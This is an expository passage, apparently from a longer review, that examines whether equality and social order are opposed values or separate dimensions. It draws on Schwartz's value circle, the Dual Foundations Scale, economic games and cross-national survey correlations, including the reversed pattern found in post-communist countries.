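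People's views on inequality in the family predicted their views on inequality in the nation, and the same was true of social control. But views on inequality in one setting did not strongly predict views on control in the other. People who tolerated more inequality tended to place themselves further to the right, as did people who supported more control, so the same position on the left–right scale could reflect either view.

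Seven months later, 279 of the participants answered again. After allowing for random error, the correlation between a person's two scores was 0.83 for national inequality, 0.66 for national social control, and 0.67 and 0.70 for the two family dimensions. Between the two surveys, the United States went through a presidential election and much of a pandemic. A dimension that was mostly noise would not have produced scores this stable.

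The two dimensions may be less separate than these results suggest. The researchers wrote 24 items and kept the 10 that worked best, favouring items that correlated well with others on the same topic. They dropped every item about inequality in power, partly because those items seemed to overlap with social control. That is a reasonable way to build a clear scale, but equality and order are perhaps most likely to overlap on questions of power. Someone who thinks leaders deserve obedience, for example, accepts one kind of inequality. The second study confirmed the two-factor structure using only the final items, but its participants had also taken part in the first.

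The sample also leaned left, with an average position of 31 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), which could have weakened the link between the dimensions. In the town with four equal groups of citizens, equality and order are uncorrelated. If a survey there misses half of the people who are high on order only, as one with too few conservatives might, the two values will have a correlation of about +0.17 among respondents. Similarly, a moderate opposition between the values in the whole country could look weak in a left-leaning sample.

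### Why there might be two

Claessens and colleagues proposed the theory behind the scale in 2020. It starts from two problems of living in groups. In the first step of human social evolution, people responded to scarcity by cooperating more widely and sharing what they gained. People could then profit by taking a share without contributing, or by competing for a larger one. In the second step, groups marked their boundaries with shared customs and began to enforce norms. Enforcement makes it easier for many people to act together, but it leaves individuals less room to find better ways of doing things.

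In this theory, the two dimensions come from differences in how people respond to each problem. A hunter who thinks everyone should get the same share of the meat may want a strict chief to enforce equal shares, or may want no chief at all.

Finding two factors gives the theory only limited support, because Duckitt's account also predicts two. Group life could involve two trade-offs even if everyone who favoured sharing also disliked control. The theory more specifically predicts how people will behave: cooperation with strangers should correlate with views on inequality, and conformity with views on social control. Its proponents tested this in New Zealand with games played for real money.

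In the first study, 991 adults from a long-running national survey played eight anonymous games. In one, each of four players decided how much of 100 points to put into a common pool, which the organisers doubled and divided equally among the four. For every point a player contributed, that player lost half a point overall and each of the other three gained half a point. In other games, players could give up some of their own points to take points away from someone who had behaved selfishly. The decisions formed two factors, cooperation and punishment.

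People one standard deviation higher on social dominance orientation (SDO) were, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on cooperation (standardised effect −0.24). Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) had almost no relationship with cooperation (−0.02). People who cooperated more also held more left-wing views on redistribution, welfare and other economic matters, with a combined effect of 0.29.

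Contrary to the theory and the researchers' expectations, people with high RWA did not punish more (the effect was −0.01), while people with high SDO punished slightly more (0.13). One possible reason is that authoritarians want the state to punish offenders and have no particular wish to do it themselves. Another is that players used punishment to get ahead of others.

In a second study, 609 of the same people completed two tests of conformity. In one, "the rule" was to put balls into a particular bucket, though another bucket paid twice as much and nobody would penalise them for using it. RWA did not predict who followed the rule (correlation 0.02). In the other, people estimated the number of animals in a picture, saw someone else's estimate, and could then change their own. A person who first guessed 50, saw an estimate of 60 and changed to 54 would move 40 per cent of the way.

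People with higher RWA moved further. The slope was 0.16 on the model's log-odds scale (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.24), so someone who would have moved 30 per cent of the way would move about 33 per cent if they were one unit higher on RWA. The slope for SDO was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15). Because the intervals overlap, the test is better evidence that RWA matters than that SDO does not. People who moved further were also more likely to support religious instruction in schools and oppose abortion, but their economic views were no different.

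The Americans who answered the Dual Foundations Scale did similar tasks, and only part of the New Zealand pattern reappeared.

| Behaviour | New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness in games with money | Higher with SDO, unrelated to RWA | Higher with support for inequality, and with support for control in the family |
| Following a rule that costs money | Unrelated to RWA | Higher with support for social control |
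| Moving towards another person's estimate | Higher with RWA | Unrelated to RWA or support for social control |

Selfishness was linked to tolerance of inequality in both countries. Lavender Forsyth and colleagues found that 311 of the 489 Americans asked to divide a dollar with a stranger split it evenly, which left little variation to explain. Each conformity task was linked to views on order in one country but not the other. The estimation task may have found no link in the United States because the sample was smaller and the task was shorter. But if sample size mattered, the rule-following task should have found a link in New Zealand, where it had more participants. The behavioural evidence that views on equality have a cooperative side is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that a general tendency to conform underlies views on order.

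### More factors and other populations

Some researchers find more than two dimensions. The psychologist Gerard Saucier took words ending in "-ism" from a dictionary, turned their definitions into statements and asked people how much they agreed with them. His later work identifies five factors: tradition-oriented religiousness, unmitigated self-interest, communal rationalism (trust in reason and shared institutions), subjective spirituality and inequality aversion. *SDI Brief Tables*, a set of statistics for the survey, includes a scale for government interventionism as an extra factor.

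Saucier's five-factor model does not support a single axis from equality to order, but it also raises a problem for the view that there must be exactly two dimensions. Inequality aversion has its own factor, but order does not. Respect for custom belongs mostly with traditional religiousness, while support for stable public institutions is closer to communal rationalism. This resembles the difference between order as conformity and order as safety under law. A researcher who includes enough questions about both kinds of order may need three dimensions for equality and order alone.

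The number of factors researchers find also depends on which questions a survey includes. For example, a survey with no questions about spirituality will not produce a spirituality factor. Researchers can often combine several factors into two broad ones. They have done this with five kinds of moral concern, grouping care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and purity. Two dimensions may summarize such data well, but people who value authority highly and purity very little will look average on the second dimension.

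The interventionism scale also shows how a single question can set equality against order. One of its items is that government should only punish crimes, enforce contracts and provide national defence. Someone who wants both safe streets and a welfare state has to reject this item, even though they support all three functions. Agreement would suggest that a person wants order and little else from the state, so a survey made up of such items could easily produce a single axis.

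Nearly all of this evidence comes from rich English-speaking democracies. Braithwaite worked in Australia. The New Zealand players were 52 years old on average and two-thirds were women, while the Americans who tried the new scale were 31 on average. People in these countries share a political vocabulary and learn early to associate equality with the left and order with the right. This vocabulary may strengthen the link between the two values, but it also gives people practice in thinking about economic and social questions separately. Because the correlation between support for inequality and support for social control is positive in some countries and negative in others, the weak link among Americans can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

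The Dual Foundations Scale allows a wider test because researchers can name any group in its items, including a village or the speakers of a language. If the evolutionary theory is right, the answers of people who have never heard of the political left and right should still form two factors, whether or not the two are correlated.

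## Where equality and order lie on the circle of values

Researchers have tested Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, in far more countries than any pair of separate scales for equality and order. Two values on the circle can have different opposites and still conflict to some degree, which is impossible on a single axis or on two independent scales.

### Ten values, four groups, two axes

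Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements that he thinks every society has to meet: people's biological needs, coordination between individuals, and the survival of groups. He arranges the values in a circle by whether acting on one fits or conflicts with acting on another. Someone who works every evening for a promotion (achievement) has less time for a friend who needs help (benevolence), so these two values lie on opposite sides. Helping friends and being polite usually go together, so benevolence and conformity are neighbours.

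The table follows the circle round, and the last value in it, self-direction, is next to the first.

| Group | Basic values in order | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Equality, social justice, helpfulness |
| Conservation | Conformity and tradition (side by side), security | Obedience, respect for tradition, social order |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Authority, wealth, ambition |
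| Openness to change | Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction | Pleasure, an exciting life, freedom |

Equality belongs to the self-transcendence group, as part of universalism, which covers tolerance and concern for all people and for nature. Social order belongs to the conservation group, as part of security. These two groups are next to each other on the circle. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, which includes dominance and personal success, and conservation is opposite openness to change, which includes novelty and independence.

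American political attitudes divide in a similar way. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe a study by Ashton and colleagues of 922 adults' views on 27 issues. The views formed two dimensions, one running from compassion to competition and the other from moral regulation to individual freedom. The first was related to the self-transcendence axis and the second to the conservation axis.

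Equality and order look less compatible when the circle is divided into ten values instead of four groups. Benevolence, conformity and tradition lie between universalism and security. Conformity and tradition share a wedge, so the circle has nine wedges. If the wedges were equal, universalism and security would be 120 degrees apart.

To see what an angle implies, suppose that people differ in only two tendencies, u and v, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. Let the importance of a value at angle α be

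u·cos α + v·sin α.

The correlation between two values is then the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for neighbouring groups, which are 90 degrees apart. It falls to −0.5 at 120 degrees and to −1 for direct opposites. Schwartz predicts only the sequence of values around the circle, not the angles between them, so his theory is compatible with equality and order being unrelated or moderately opposed.

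Schwartz calls universalism and security opposed. This seems to conflict with Braithwaite's finding that her harmony and security orientations, which are close in content to universalism and security, were relatively independent. They had positive correlations of 0.12, 0.23 and 0.38 in three of her samples. Schwartz replies that the two orientations had opposite relationships with voting, willingness to protest, and attitudes to income redistribution and crime control. He also argues that people's tendency to rate all values high or all values low hid the opposition. In his own data, universalism and security have a weak positive correlation in the raw ratings and a negative one after he corrects for this tendency.

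His first reply shows that politics often sets the two values against each other. But a vote that depends on the difference between two ratings will correlate positively with one and negatively with the other, even if the ratings are unrelated. His second reply relies on centring the ratings, which lowers correlations whatever people think. Among ten centred values, the average pair would have a correlation of about −0.11, so a slightly negative correlation between universalism and security would not show that those two are especially opposed.

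### How researchers draw the circle

Schwartz tested the theory with multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of the correlations between every pair of values into a map. A computer places a point for each value on a plane, then moves the points until it can't improve the fit between the distances and the correlations any further. In a perfect fit, the pair with the highest correlation would be the closest together, the pair with the next highest would be the second closest, and so on. Researchers call the remaining mismatch "stress".

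Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators collected ratings of 56 values from 25,863 people, mostly teachers and students, in 97 samples from 44 countries. He drew boundaries around values of the same type on each sample's map. He counted a region as security, for example, if at least 70 per cent of its values were ones he had expected to express security. The axis from openness to conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the axis from self-transcendence to self-enhancement in 94. Equality fell in the universalism region in about three-quarters of the samples, and social order fell in the security region in about four-fifths. Drawing boundaries on a finished map involves some judgement, but it would be hard to get such consistent results from randomly placed values.

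The map shows which correlations are higher than others, but not whether any is positive or negative. If people's ratings of the four groups varied equally and had the correlations in the first row of this table, centring would change those correlations to the ones in the second row.

| Ratings | Neighbouring groups | Opposite groups |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Centred | −0.2 | −0.6 |

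In both rows, neighbouring values have a higher correlation than opposite values, so both rows give the same map, a perfect square. In the raw ratings, people who care more about self-transcendence also tend to care more about conservation and, to a lesser extent, about self-enhancement, the supposed opposite of self-transcendence. In the centred ratings, both relationships are negative. People may therefore tend to hold two values together even when the map places them on opposite sides.

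Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found much the same in real data. In six data sets, 76 to 100 per cent of the correlations among the raw ratings of the ten values were positive. Scaling still produced the circle whether or not they centred the ratings first, but centring made it rounder.

### Correlations in 104 countries

Researchers have to look at the correlations between values to find out which ones people hold together. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) reports these correlations for 376 samples from 104 countries, with 466,047 respondents in all. The data came from six rounds of the European Social Survey, two waves of the World Values Survey, and Schwartz's surveys of teachers and students. Some respondents rated abstract values, and others judged how much they resembled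 a person for whom something was important. Rudnev and colleagues centred each person's answers, calculated the correlations among the four groups of values separately in each sample, and averaged them with a model that allows the true correlation to differ between samples.

The last column of the table gives their averages. The other two columns show what perfect data would look like if centred values had two equally important dimensions, or only one dimension with self-transcendence and conservation together at one end.

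| Pair of groups | Two equal dimensions | One dimension | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence and conservation | 0 | +1 | +0.08 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | 0 | +1 | +0.09 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |
| Openness and conservation | −1 | −1 | −0.73 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | −1 | −1 | −0.56 |

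The groups containing equality and order correlate at +0.08, which is quite high compared with the average for four centred groups. Centring forces their correlations to average about −0.33 rather than zero, and the six averages here have a mean of −0.32.

The correlation between self-transcendence and conservation also varied widely across the samples, from −0.45 to +0.55. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, it was positive in 20 of 29 countries. Among the teachers who completed Schwartz's survey, it was slightly negative on average (−0.07). By contrast, conservation and self-enhancement, which are also neighbours on the circle, were negatively correlated in almost every sample.

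When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring, nearly all the correlations were positive, even between groups of values on opposite sides of the circle, but their order from highest to lowest was similar. The theory's negative correlations therefore depend on centring, though its claims about which values are more compatible do not. Some people may give high ratings out of habit, so the raw ratings do not prove that people who care more about equality also care more about power. But the survey answers alone cannot establish that any two of the four groups exclude each other.

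These figures describe broad groups of values, which may correlate differently from equality and order themselves. Self-transcendence includes helping friends as well as equality, and conservation includes religious custom as well as order. A strong link between benevolence and conformity could make the groups correlate positively even if equality and order were unrelated or mildly opposed, as Schwartz's corrected figures for universalism and security suggest. People also think of different things when they rate equality. Hanel and colleagues report that when people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom described situations in which equality mattered, some thought of treating their children alike, others of equal pay for women, and others of ending racism. Those who think of their children may not connect equality with politics.

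### One axis in poorer countries, two in richer ones

The four groups can be paired in two further ways, each dividing the circle in half. Self-transcendence and conservation both concern a person's relations with others, while openness and self-enhancement concern a person's own interests and abilities. Rudnev and colleagues call this division social versus personal focus. The other division, growth versus self-protection, pairs self-transcendence with openness, because both involve expanding beyond the self or the familiar, and conservation with self-enhancement, because both can be ways of coping with anxiety.

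Equality and order are on the same side of the first division and on opposite sides of the second. How the two groups correlate therefore depends on which division matters more. If the four groups vary equally, the averages in the table imply that the social–personal contrast accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in relative importance and the growth–protection contrast for 29 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent belongs to a third contrast, which sets self-transcendence and self-enhancement together against the other two groups. The correlation between self-transcendence and conservation is the first share minus the other two:

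0.54 − 0.29 − 0.17 = 0.08.

In a country where growth against self-protection mattered more and social against personal focus mattered less, this correlation would fall and could become negative.

Rudnev and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they compared countries by average income. They measured income on a logarithmic scale, so doubling it counts the same in poor and rich countries. With average schooling held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in income was associated with a fall of about 0.12 in the correlation between self-transcendence and conservation, and a rise of about 0.11 in the correlation between self-transcendence and openness. Both effects were somewhat larger in the 211 samples where the researchers could also control for income inequality. Income alone explained up to 40 per cent of the differences between samples, depending on the pair of value groups.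 The results for neighbouring groups were similar without centring.

Rudnev and colleagues conclude that values tend to have one dimension in poorer countries and two in richer ones. The single dimension in poorer countries runs from people who give priority to others' welfare, custom and stability to people who give priority to their own success, pleasure and independence. So equality and order are most likely to be on the same side of the axis, rather than at opposite ends, in the countries where a single axis fits best.

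Rudnev and colleagues summarise an earlier classification that sorted Europeans into five value types. About 80 per cent of respondents belonged to four types that lined up from social to personal focus. The second dimension distinguishes the other 20 per cent, who gave high priority to both self-transcendence and openness. This fifth type was more common in richer countries, and in some poorer countries the researchers found no one who belonged to it.

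Rudnev and colleagues explain the role of income with Maslow's hierarchy of needs. When many people struggle to meet basic needs, they concentrate on protecting themselves, and fewer develop an interest in growth. Greater wealth gives people more goals to choose from, so their values vary in more ways. This is plausible, but average national income is a poor measure of whether a particular respondent feels secure. The results for schooling also do not fit easily with a general explanation based on development. With income held constant, countries with more years of schooling had a slightly higher correlation between self-transcendence and conservation, the opposite of the effect of income. The researchers suggest that schools may teach children to put social goals before personal ones, or that the result may be a side effect of the overlap between schooling and income.

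All these correlations compare people within a country, and national averages can behave differently. Korotayev, Zinkina and Meshcherina (2019), in *Human Values and Modernization*, correlated countries' positions on Schwartz's two axes. Openness and self-enhancement correlated at −0.35 across Europe and its former settler colonies, and at +0.65 across Asia and Africa. So the countries that lean towards self-transcendence tend to be the more open ones in the first group and the more conservative ones in the second. These national figures can't replace surveys of individuals, because a citizen of an open and egalitarian country may still value both equality and order.

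### The circle within one person

Schwartz's theory is about individuals who find some goals hard to pursue together. A correlation across people does not show that anyone feels such a conflict, because people may adopt their values as a package. A closer test is whether each person's own priorities follow the circle. If they do, someone who ranks universalism highest should rank benevolence and self-direction next, and power and achievement lowest.

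Gollan and Witte (2014) tested how well the circle fits individual European respondents. Rudnev and colleagues report that it fitted more than 70 per cent of them quite well, though less well in southern and eastern Europe. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017) used a different method on samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, and concluded that the circle describes the priorities of almost every individual.

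They used a two-dimensional unfolding model, which places people and values on the same map. The more important a value is to a person, the closer the two points should be. The model does not assume a circle, so the values could have formed some other shape.

Even a circle that fits every individual would not divide people into supporters of equality and supporters of order, because a person can favour both. If the nine wedges lie on a circle with a radius of 1, universalism and security are 120 degrees apart. A person halfway between the centre and the edge, in the direction of the border between benevolence and conformity, is 0.87 from both universalism and security, but 1.5 from hedonism. That person gives universalism and security fairly high priority. A person on the other side of the centre, near hedonism, gives them both low priority.

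The 2017 study used centred ratings, so its map can only show relative priorities. Borg and Bardi reanalysed the same samples with raw ratings. The circle disappeared in two dimensions but came back when they added a third. The values lay almost flat on a disc, and people who gave higher ratings overall were closer to it (the correlation between distance and average rating was between −0.76 and −0.87). The third dimension therefore separates people who care a great deal about all the values, including equality and order, from people who care little about any of them.

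Borg and Bardi argue that this overall level is partly real. Among 54,673 Europeans, people with higher average ratings were more likely to say that they had a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and felt positive about themselves (0.24). Universalism correlated with a sense of direction at 0.16 in the raw ratings, but at −0.02 after centring. People guided by strong values may well feel that their lives have more direction. But the well-being questions also ask people to describe themselves, so a habit of giving favourable answers could produce some of the link.

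Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires about values in general, while Schwartz's account of conflict concerns particular actions. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, studied values during everyday activities. Adults reported for a week how important various values were in what they were doing, and repeated this twice, five to seven weeks apart. Their reports showed which values rose and fell together in one person's daily life. This pattern was stable over time but followed the circle only partly, as did the patterns for general preferences and for differences between people.

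### Changing one value to see what happens to the others

Even a correlation within one person's life may have an outside cause. A busy week at work could make achievement more important and helping friends less so, with no direct conflict between the two. Experiments can rule this out by changing one value and measuring the rest. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues ran five such experiments at Cardiff University (*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, 2009).

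The first is the most relevant to equality and order. Students ranked 16 values, four from each of Schwartz's groups. The experimenters then showed some of them an invented average of other students' rankings, which had loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace in the top four places, and asked them to explain why students might have chosen these. Other participants saw a ranking with a different group on top, and a control group did a memory task. Finally, everyone ranked 16 new values. The new conservation values included social order and obedience, and the new self-transcendence values included social justice.

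Students who had seen equality and similar values at the top ranked the new self-transcendence values an average of 2.3 places higher than the first set, and self-enhancement values 2.6 places lower. Their ranking of conservation values rose by 0.4 of a place, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Similarly, promoting tradition, politeness and two other conservation values lowered openness values by 2.2 places but left self-transcendence values about where they were.

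When some values rise in a ranking, others have to fall, but the conservation values could have fallen as easily as the self-enhancement values, and they did not. The students were not just copying what they saw, because the invented rankings gave opposite and unrelated values about the same average place. This is good evidence that people can come to care more about a group of values that includes equality without caring less about a group that includes order. It is less conclusive about equality and order themselves, because Maio and colleagues averaged four values in each group, so a rise in obedience could have hidden a fall in social order. They also measured the change within a single session, among students at one British university.

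The other four experiments used priming, which brings an idea to mind without asking people to change their views. In one, 58 students rearranged scrambled sentences containing words for security (such as "social order" and "clean"), words for self-direction (such as "freedom"), or names of clothes. They then worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons. Those primed with security asked for a new pen or used the cleaning wipes sooner than those primed with self-direction. In another, 60 students answered quiz questions and could ask to learn more about the answers. Those primed with self-direction wanted to know more about 46 per cent of the questions they couldn't answer, compared with 24 per cent for those primed with security and 36 per cent for the control group.

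Achievement and benevolence were opposed in the same way. Students primed with achievement found more words in a puzzle than the control group and volunteered less time for unpaid research. Students primed with benevolence volunteered more time and found somewhat fewer words. In the remaining experiment, words about tradition made students less inclined to deny having bad qualities, while words about stimulation made them more inclined.

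These results fit the two axes, but they are weaker evidence than the first experiment. In the tests of security and self-direction, the only clearly significant difference was between the two primed groups, not between either of them and the control group. Other psychologists have since failed to replicate several well-known priming effects, which is a reason to be cautious about small studies like these. None of the four experiments primed equality or checked whether a value affects behaviour linked to its neighbours on the circle. So even if the effects are real, they support the idea that order competes with independence but don't show whether thinking about order makes people behave less equally.

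## Why equality and order go together in some countries and not in others

The link between equality and order varies by country in people's political opinions, as it does in Schwartz's values. Americans with traditional views on morality tend to oppose redistribution, while people with such views in much of eastern Europe tend to support it. The two main explanations for why a left–right line exists predict it in different places.

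### A shared need or a learned package

The first explanation is psychological. In *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition*, Jost, Glaser and colleagues (2003) combined results from 88 samples in 12 countries, with 22,818 cases. They define the core of conservatism as resistance to change and justification of inequality, and trace both to a need to manage uncertainty and threat. Conservatism correlated at 0.50 with anxiety about death, 0.34 with dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity, and 0.26 with needs for order, structure and closure. On this view, people who find uncertainty hard to bear hold on to both familiar customs and the familiar ranking of rich and poor. Since people everywhere have such needs, those who value order more should usually value equality less.

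These correlations do not show that one need produces both halves of conservatism. Suppose a need for order correlates at 0.4 with resistance to change and at zero with acceptance of inequality, and the two halves are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The need will still correlate with their sum at 0.4/√2, or about 0.28, which is close to the figure for order, structure and closure.

In their later review, Jost and colleagues also give a historical reason why resistance to change and acceptance of inequality go together. Western societies have moved slowly towards equality since the Middle Ages, so people who resisted change were usually defending a more hierarchical society.

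The second explanation comes from political science. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) introduced the idea of constraint, the degree to which a person's position on one political matter predicts their position on another. If an American opposes expanding Social Security, the state pension scheme, one would guess that they also oppose steeply progressive taxes and federal aid to schools. Converse argued that logic explains little of why such guesses succeed. It is inconsistent to want higher spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget, yet Americans who wanted more welfare services at the time were also more likely to want tax cuts. He also describes the Shakers, a celibate religious community that held property in common and wore plain dress. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to shun technology and were surprised to find them inventing labour-saving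 machines.

Converse thought the sources of constraint were mainly social. Very few people work out a broad set of political ideas for themselves. The rest receive the ideas in "packages" and learn which ones belong together, often without learning why. This takes information, so constraint should be strongest among people who follow politics. Which ideas go together should depend on the local package, so citizens of a country whose parties combined strict morality with generous welfare could learn to combine them too. Converse also allowed for a simpler social cause: two ideas may go together because both suit people in a particular position in society.

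Coppock and Green (2022) returned to Converse's distinction between holding a consistent set of opinions and adjusting the others when one changes. A sample of political elites had consistent opinions but did not make such adjustments. One of their experiments suggests that elites may be more likely to be scolded for inconsistency, which would keep their opinions consistent even if nothing connected them internally. These results support Converse, but they are weaker evidence against the psychological account, because changing someone's mind about one policy need not change their underlying needs.

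### Cultural and economic views in 99 nations

The two explanations predict different survey results outside the United States. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) used 229 national surveys from the World Values Survey, covering 325,802 respondents in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. They measured cultural views in three areas: sexual morality (abortion and homosexuality), immigration, and women's role in the workforce. Their two economic measures were views on private or government ownership of business and views on social welfare, which combined opinions on income inequality and on the government's duty to provide for people.

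A higher score on any measure means a more right-wing view. A positive correlation therefore means that people who defend traditional order tend to oppose economic equality, which is the familiar left–right pattern. A negative correlation means that people who defend traditional order tend to support economic equality.

| Cultural view | Economic view | Average correlation | Nations significantly positive | Nations significantly negative |
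|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality | Social welfare | −0.027 | 15.3% | 37.8% |
| Sexual morality | Business ownership | −0.023 | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration | Social welfare | −0.046 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration | Business ownership | −0.058 | 7.4% | 58.0% |
| Women's role | Social welfare | −0.013 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role | Business ownership | −0.023 | 8.2% | 34.0% |

For every pair of measures, the left–right pattern was less common than its opposite, but both patterns were weak. The surveys averaged about 3,300 respondents per nation, enough for a correlation of only 0.035 in either direction to count as significant. In a nation in the last column, people's views on morality and welfare may therefore be almost unrelated.

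Even so, the differences between nations are mostly real. With 3,300 respondents, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.017, but the national correlations between sexual morality and social welfare have a standard deviation of 0.079.

Malka and colleagues then controlled for sex, age, education and income, and predicted each kind of view from the other. Seven of the twelve analyses gave a significant negative slope and none gave a significant positive one. They call the negative pattern "protection–freedom" because it contrasts people who want custom to protect them from moral change and the state to protect them from poverty with people who want to be left alone in both respects.

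Needs for security may help produce this pattern. The surveys from 2005 to 2014 included a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which Malka and colleagues used to score each person on tradition, security and conformity against self-direction and stimulation. People who leaned towards security were more right-wing in all five analyses of cultural views and more left-wing in all four analyses of economic views. Lower income and less schooling also went with more right-wing cultural views and more left-wing economic ones. The cultural result fits Jost's account, but the economic result is the opposite of what it predicts. That result comes from a rough five-question scale, though it was the same in both waves of surveys.

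Malka and Soto (2015) proposed that needs for security push economic views in opposite directions, which would explain why earlier studies found small and inconsistent links between the two. State provision offers material protection, which attracts people who dislike risk. But the same people also hear political messages that free markets belong with the traditional morality they already favour.

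Some invented figures show how the two influences could cancel out. Let every score have a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that one extra unit of the need for security raises cultural conservatism by 0.3. On its own, the need also lowers economic conservatism by 0.2, but among people who follow politics closely the messages add 0.4. If nothing else connects the two kinds of view, their correlation is

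0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06

among the inattentive, and

0.3 × (−0.2 + 0.4) = +0.06

among the attentive. In a country with equal numbers of each, the correlation is zero, even though the need affects both views of every citizen. A researcher who saw only the zero might conclude that cultural and economic views had nothing to do with each other.

### Political interest, wealth and a communist past

If people learn the left–right package from politics, those who care about politics should show it most clearly. Malka and colleagues measured engagement by asking people how interested they were in politics and how important it was in their lives. In four of the six pairs of measures, the link between cultural and economic conservatism was significantly more positive, or less negative, among more engaged people.

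The effect of engagement also depended on the country. Among highly engaged people in developed nations, the link tended to be flat or slightly positive. Among less engaged people, and among everyone in less developed nations, it tended to be slightly negative. Comparing nations by how traditional the average citizen was about sex showed much the same pattern. In that comparison, engagement made a significantly larger difference in the less traditional nations for all six pairs.

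Malka and colleagues suggest that where old norms have weakened, morality divides people and becomes part of their political identity. Engaged citizens then adopt the economic views that parties have attached to that identity. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not measure what parties were saying, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

A communist past made a larger difference than any of these. The correlation between views on sexual morality and social welfare was significantly negative in 78 per cent of the 27 post-communist nations and significantly positive in 4 per cent. In the other 71 nations, it was significantly negative in 23 per cent and significantly positive in 20 per cent. For immigration and business ownership, 84 per cent of post-communist nations had a significant negative correlation and none had a positive one. Communist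 governments had made economic equality part of the official order, so people there who prize stability may have stayed attached to it, as such people elsewhere stay attached to the church or the monarchy.

### Authoritarianism and dominance in Italy and beyond

Psychologists have also tried to explain why the correlation between social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) varies between countries. Where it is positive, people who support order tend to reject equality. Roccato and Ricolfi (2005), in *On the correlation between right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation*, combined the published studies and found a higher correlation in countries with strong ideological contrasts. Only in those countries was it also higher among adults than among students. We would expect this if people learn to combine support for order with opposition to equality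 through years of exposure to political conflict.

Italy is a good place to test that idea because its parties have long competed along an explicit left–right line. *The correlation between right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation* (Dallago, Cima and colleagues, 2008) reports a correlation of 0.38 between the two in a representative sample of 887 Italians. The correlation was higher among people interested in politics and lower among people for whom religion was important. A devout Catholic may well learn both respect for authority and concern for the poor from the church, a combination that would rival those offered by the left and the right.

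Interest in politics might result from having consistent views rather than cause them. Mirisola, Sibley and colleagues (2007) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *On the ideological consistency between right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation*, that varied how salient political identification was for 151 Italians. When it was more salient, SDO and RWA had a stronger positive correlation, although the average score on each scale did not change. Reminding people of their political side seems to have made them answer more like its other members. The experiment is small, but no theory based only on lasting needs would predict such a quick change in the correlation.

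Political militants fit the theory less well. They know the package better than anyone, yet Roccato and Ricolfi found that the correlation among Italian militants was positive in some samples, close to zero in others, and negative in a third group. The militants in that third group were on the right and had relatively insecure, avoidant styles of attachment to other people.

Recruitment alone could produce a negative correlation of this kind. Suppose a town has four groups of equal size: one supports both strict order and hierarchy, one supports only order, one supports only hierarchy, and one supports neither. A right-wing party attracts everyone except the last group. The correlation between the two views is zero in the town but −0.5 among the party's members, because any member who does not support one must support the other. Samples drawn from one political camp are therefore a poor guide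 to how equality and order are related in a whole population.

Across Europe, the direction of the correlation between authoritarianism and social dominance orientation follows the old Cold War border. In *On cross-national variation in the correlation between authoritarianism and social dominance orientation*, de Regt, Smits and Mortelmans (2011) built versions of the two scales from existing survey questions in 28 countries and found negative correlations in eastern European countries and positive ones elsewhere.

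### From policy views to values

Someone who defends a single axis could object that the correlations in the 99 nations are small because the questions were poor. The objection has some force. The two questions in the social welfare measure had an average correlation of only 0.22, and the two on sexual morality 0.41. The usual formula for the reliability of a score made from two such questions is 2r/(1 + r), which gives about 0.36 and 0.58. Random error would then reduce a true correlation to

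√(0.36 × 0.58) ≈ 0.46

of its real size. Correcting for this changes the average of −0.027 to about −0.06, which is still very weak. Nor can random error explain why negative correlations outnumber positive ones. The other three measures had one question each, so the same correction is not possible for them.

A more serious difficulty is that policy views are not values, and can be only weakly correlated even when the values behind them are exact opposites. Suppose that equality and order are such opposites, that concern for equality correlates at 0.3 with support for welfare, and that concern for order correlates at 0.3 with traditional views on morality. If nothing else links the two policy views, their correlation is 0.3 × 0.3 × (−1) = −0.09, or +0.09 when both are scored from left to right.

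Other influences could easily hide that trace. Poor people may support redistribution because they would gain from it, whatever they think of equality, and may hold traditional views because of where they grew up. *What's Driving the Public* (Kulin and Seymer, 2014) found that the influence of Schwartz's values on political attitudes varied a good deal between western European countries. Differences in how much party manifestos discussed the relevant issues explained part of the variation. Where parties rarely mention redistribution, two people who care equally about equality may hold quite different views on it.

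Support for redistribution can also express something narrower than a belief in equality. Of the three cultural views Malka and colleagues studied, opposition to immigration most often went with left-wing economics. Some people want a generous welfare state reserved for those they regard as real members of the nation. They would score low on equality if it were measured by Schwartz's universalism, which includes concern for strangers, but high if it were measured by a survey question about government help for the poor. Western European parties have seldom offered this combination of views, although some extreme-right parties have moved left on economics to attract voters who hold it.

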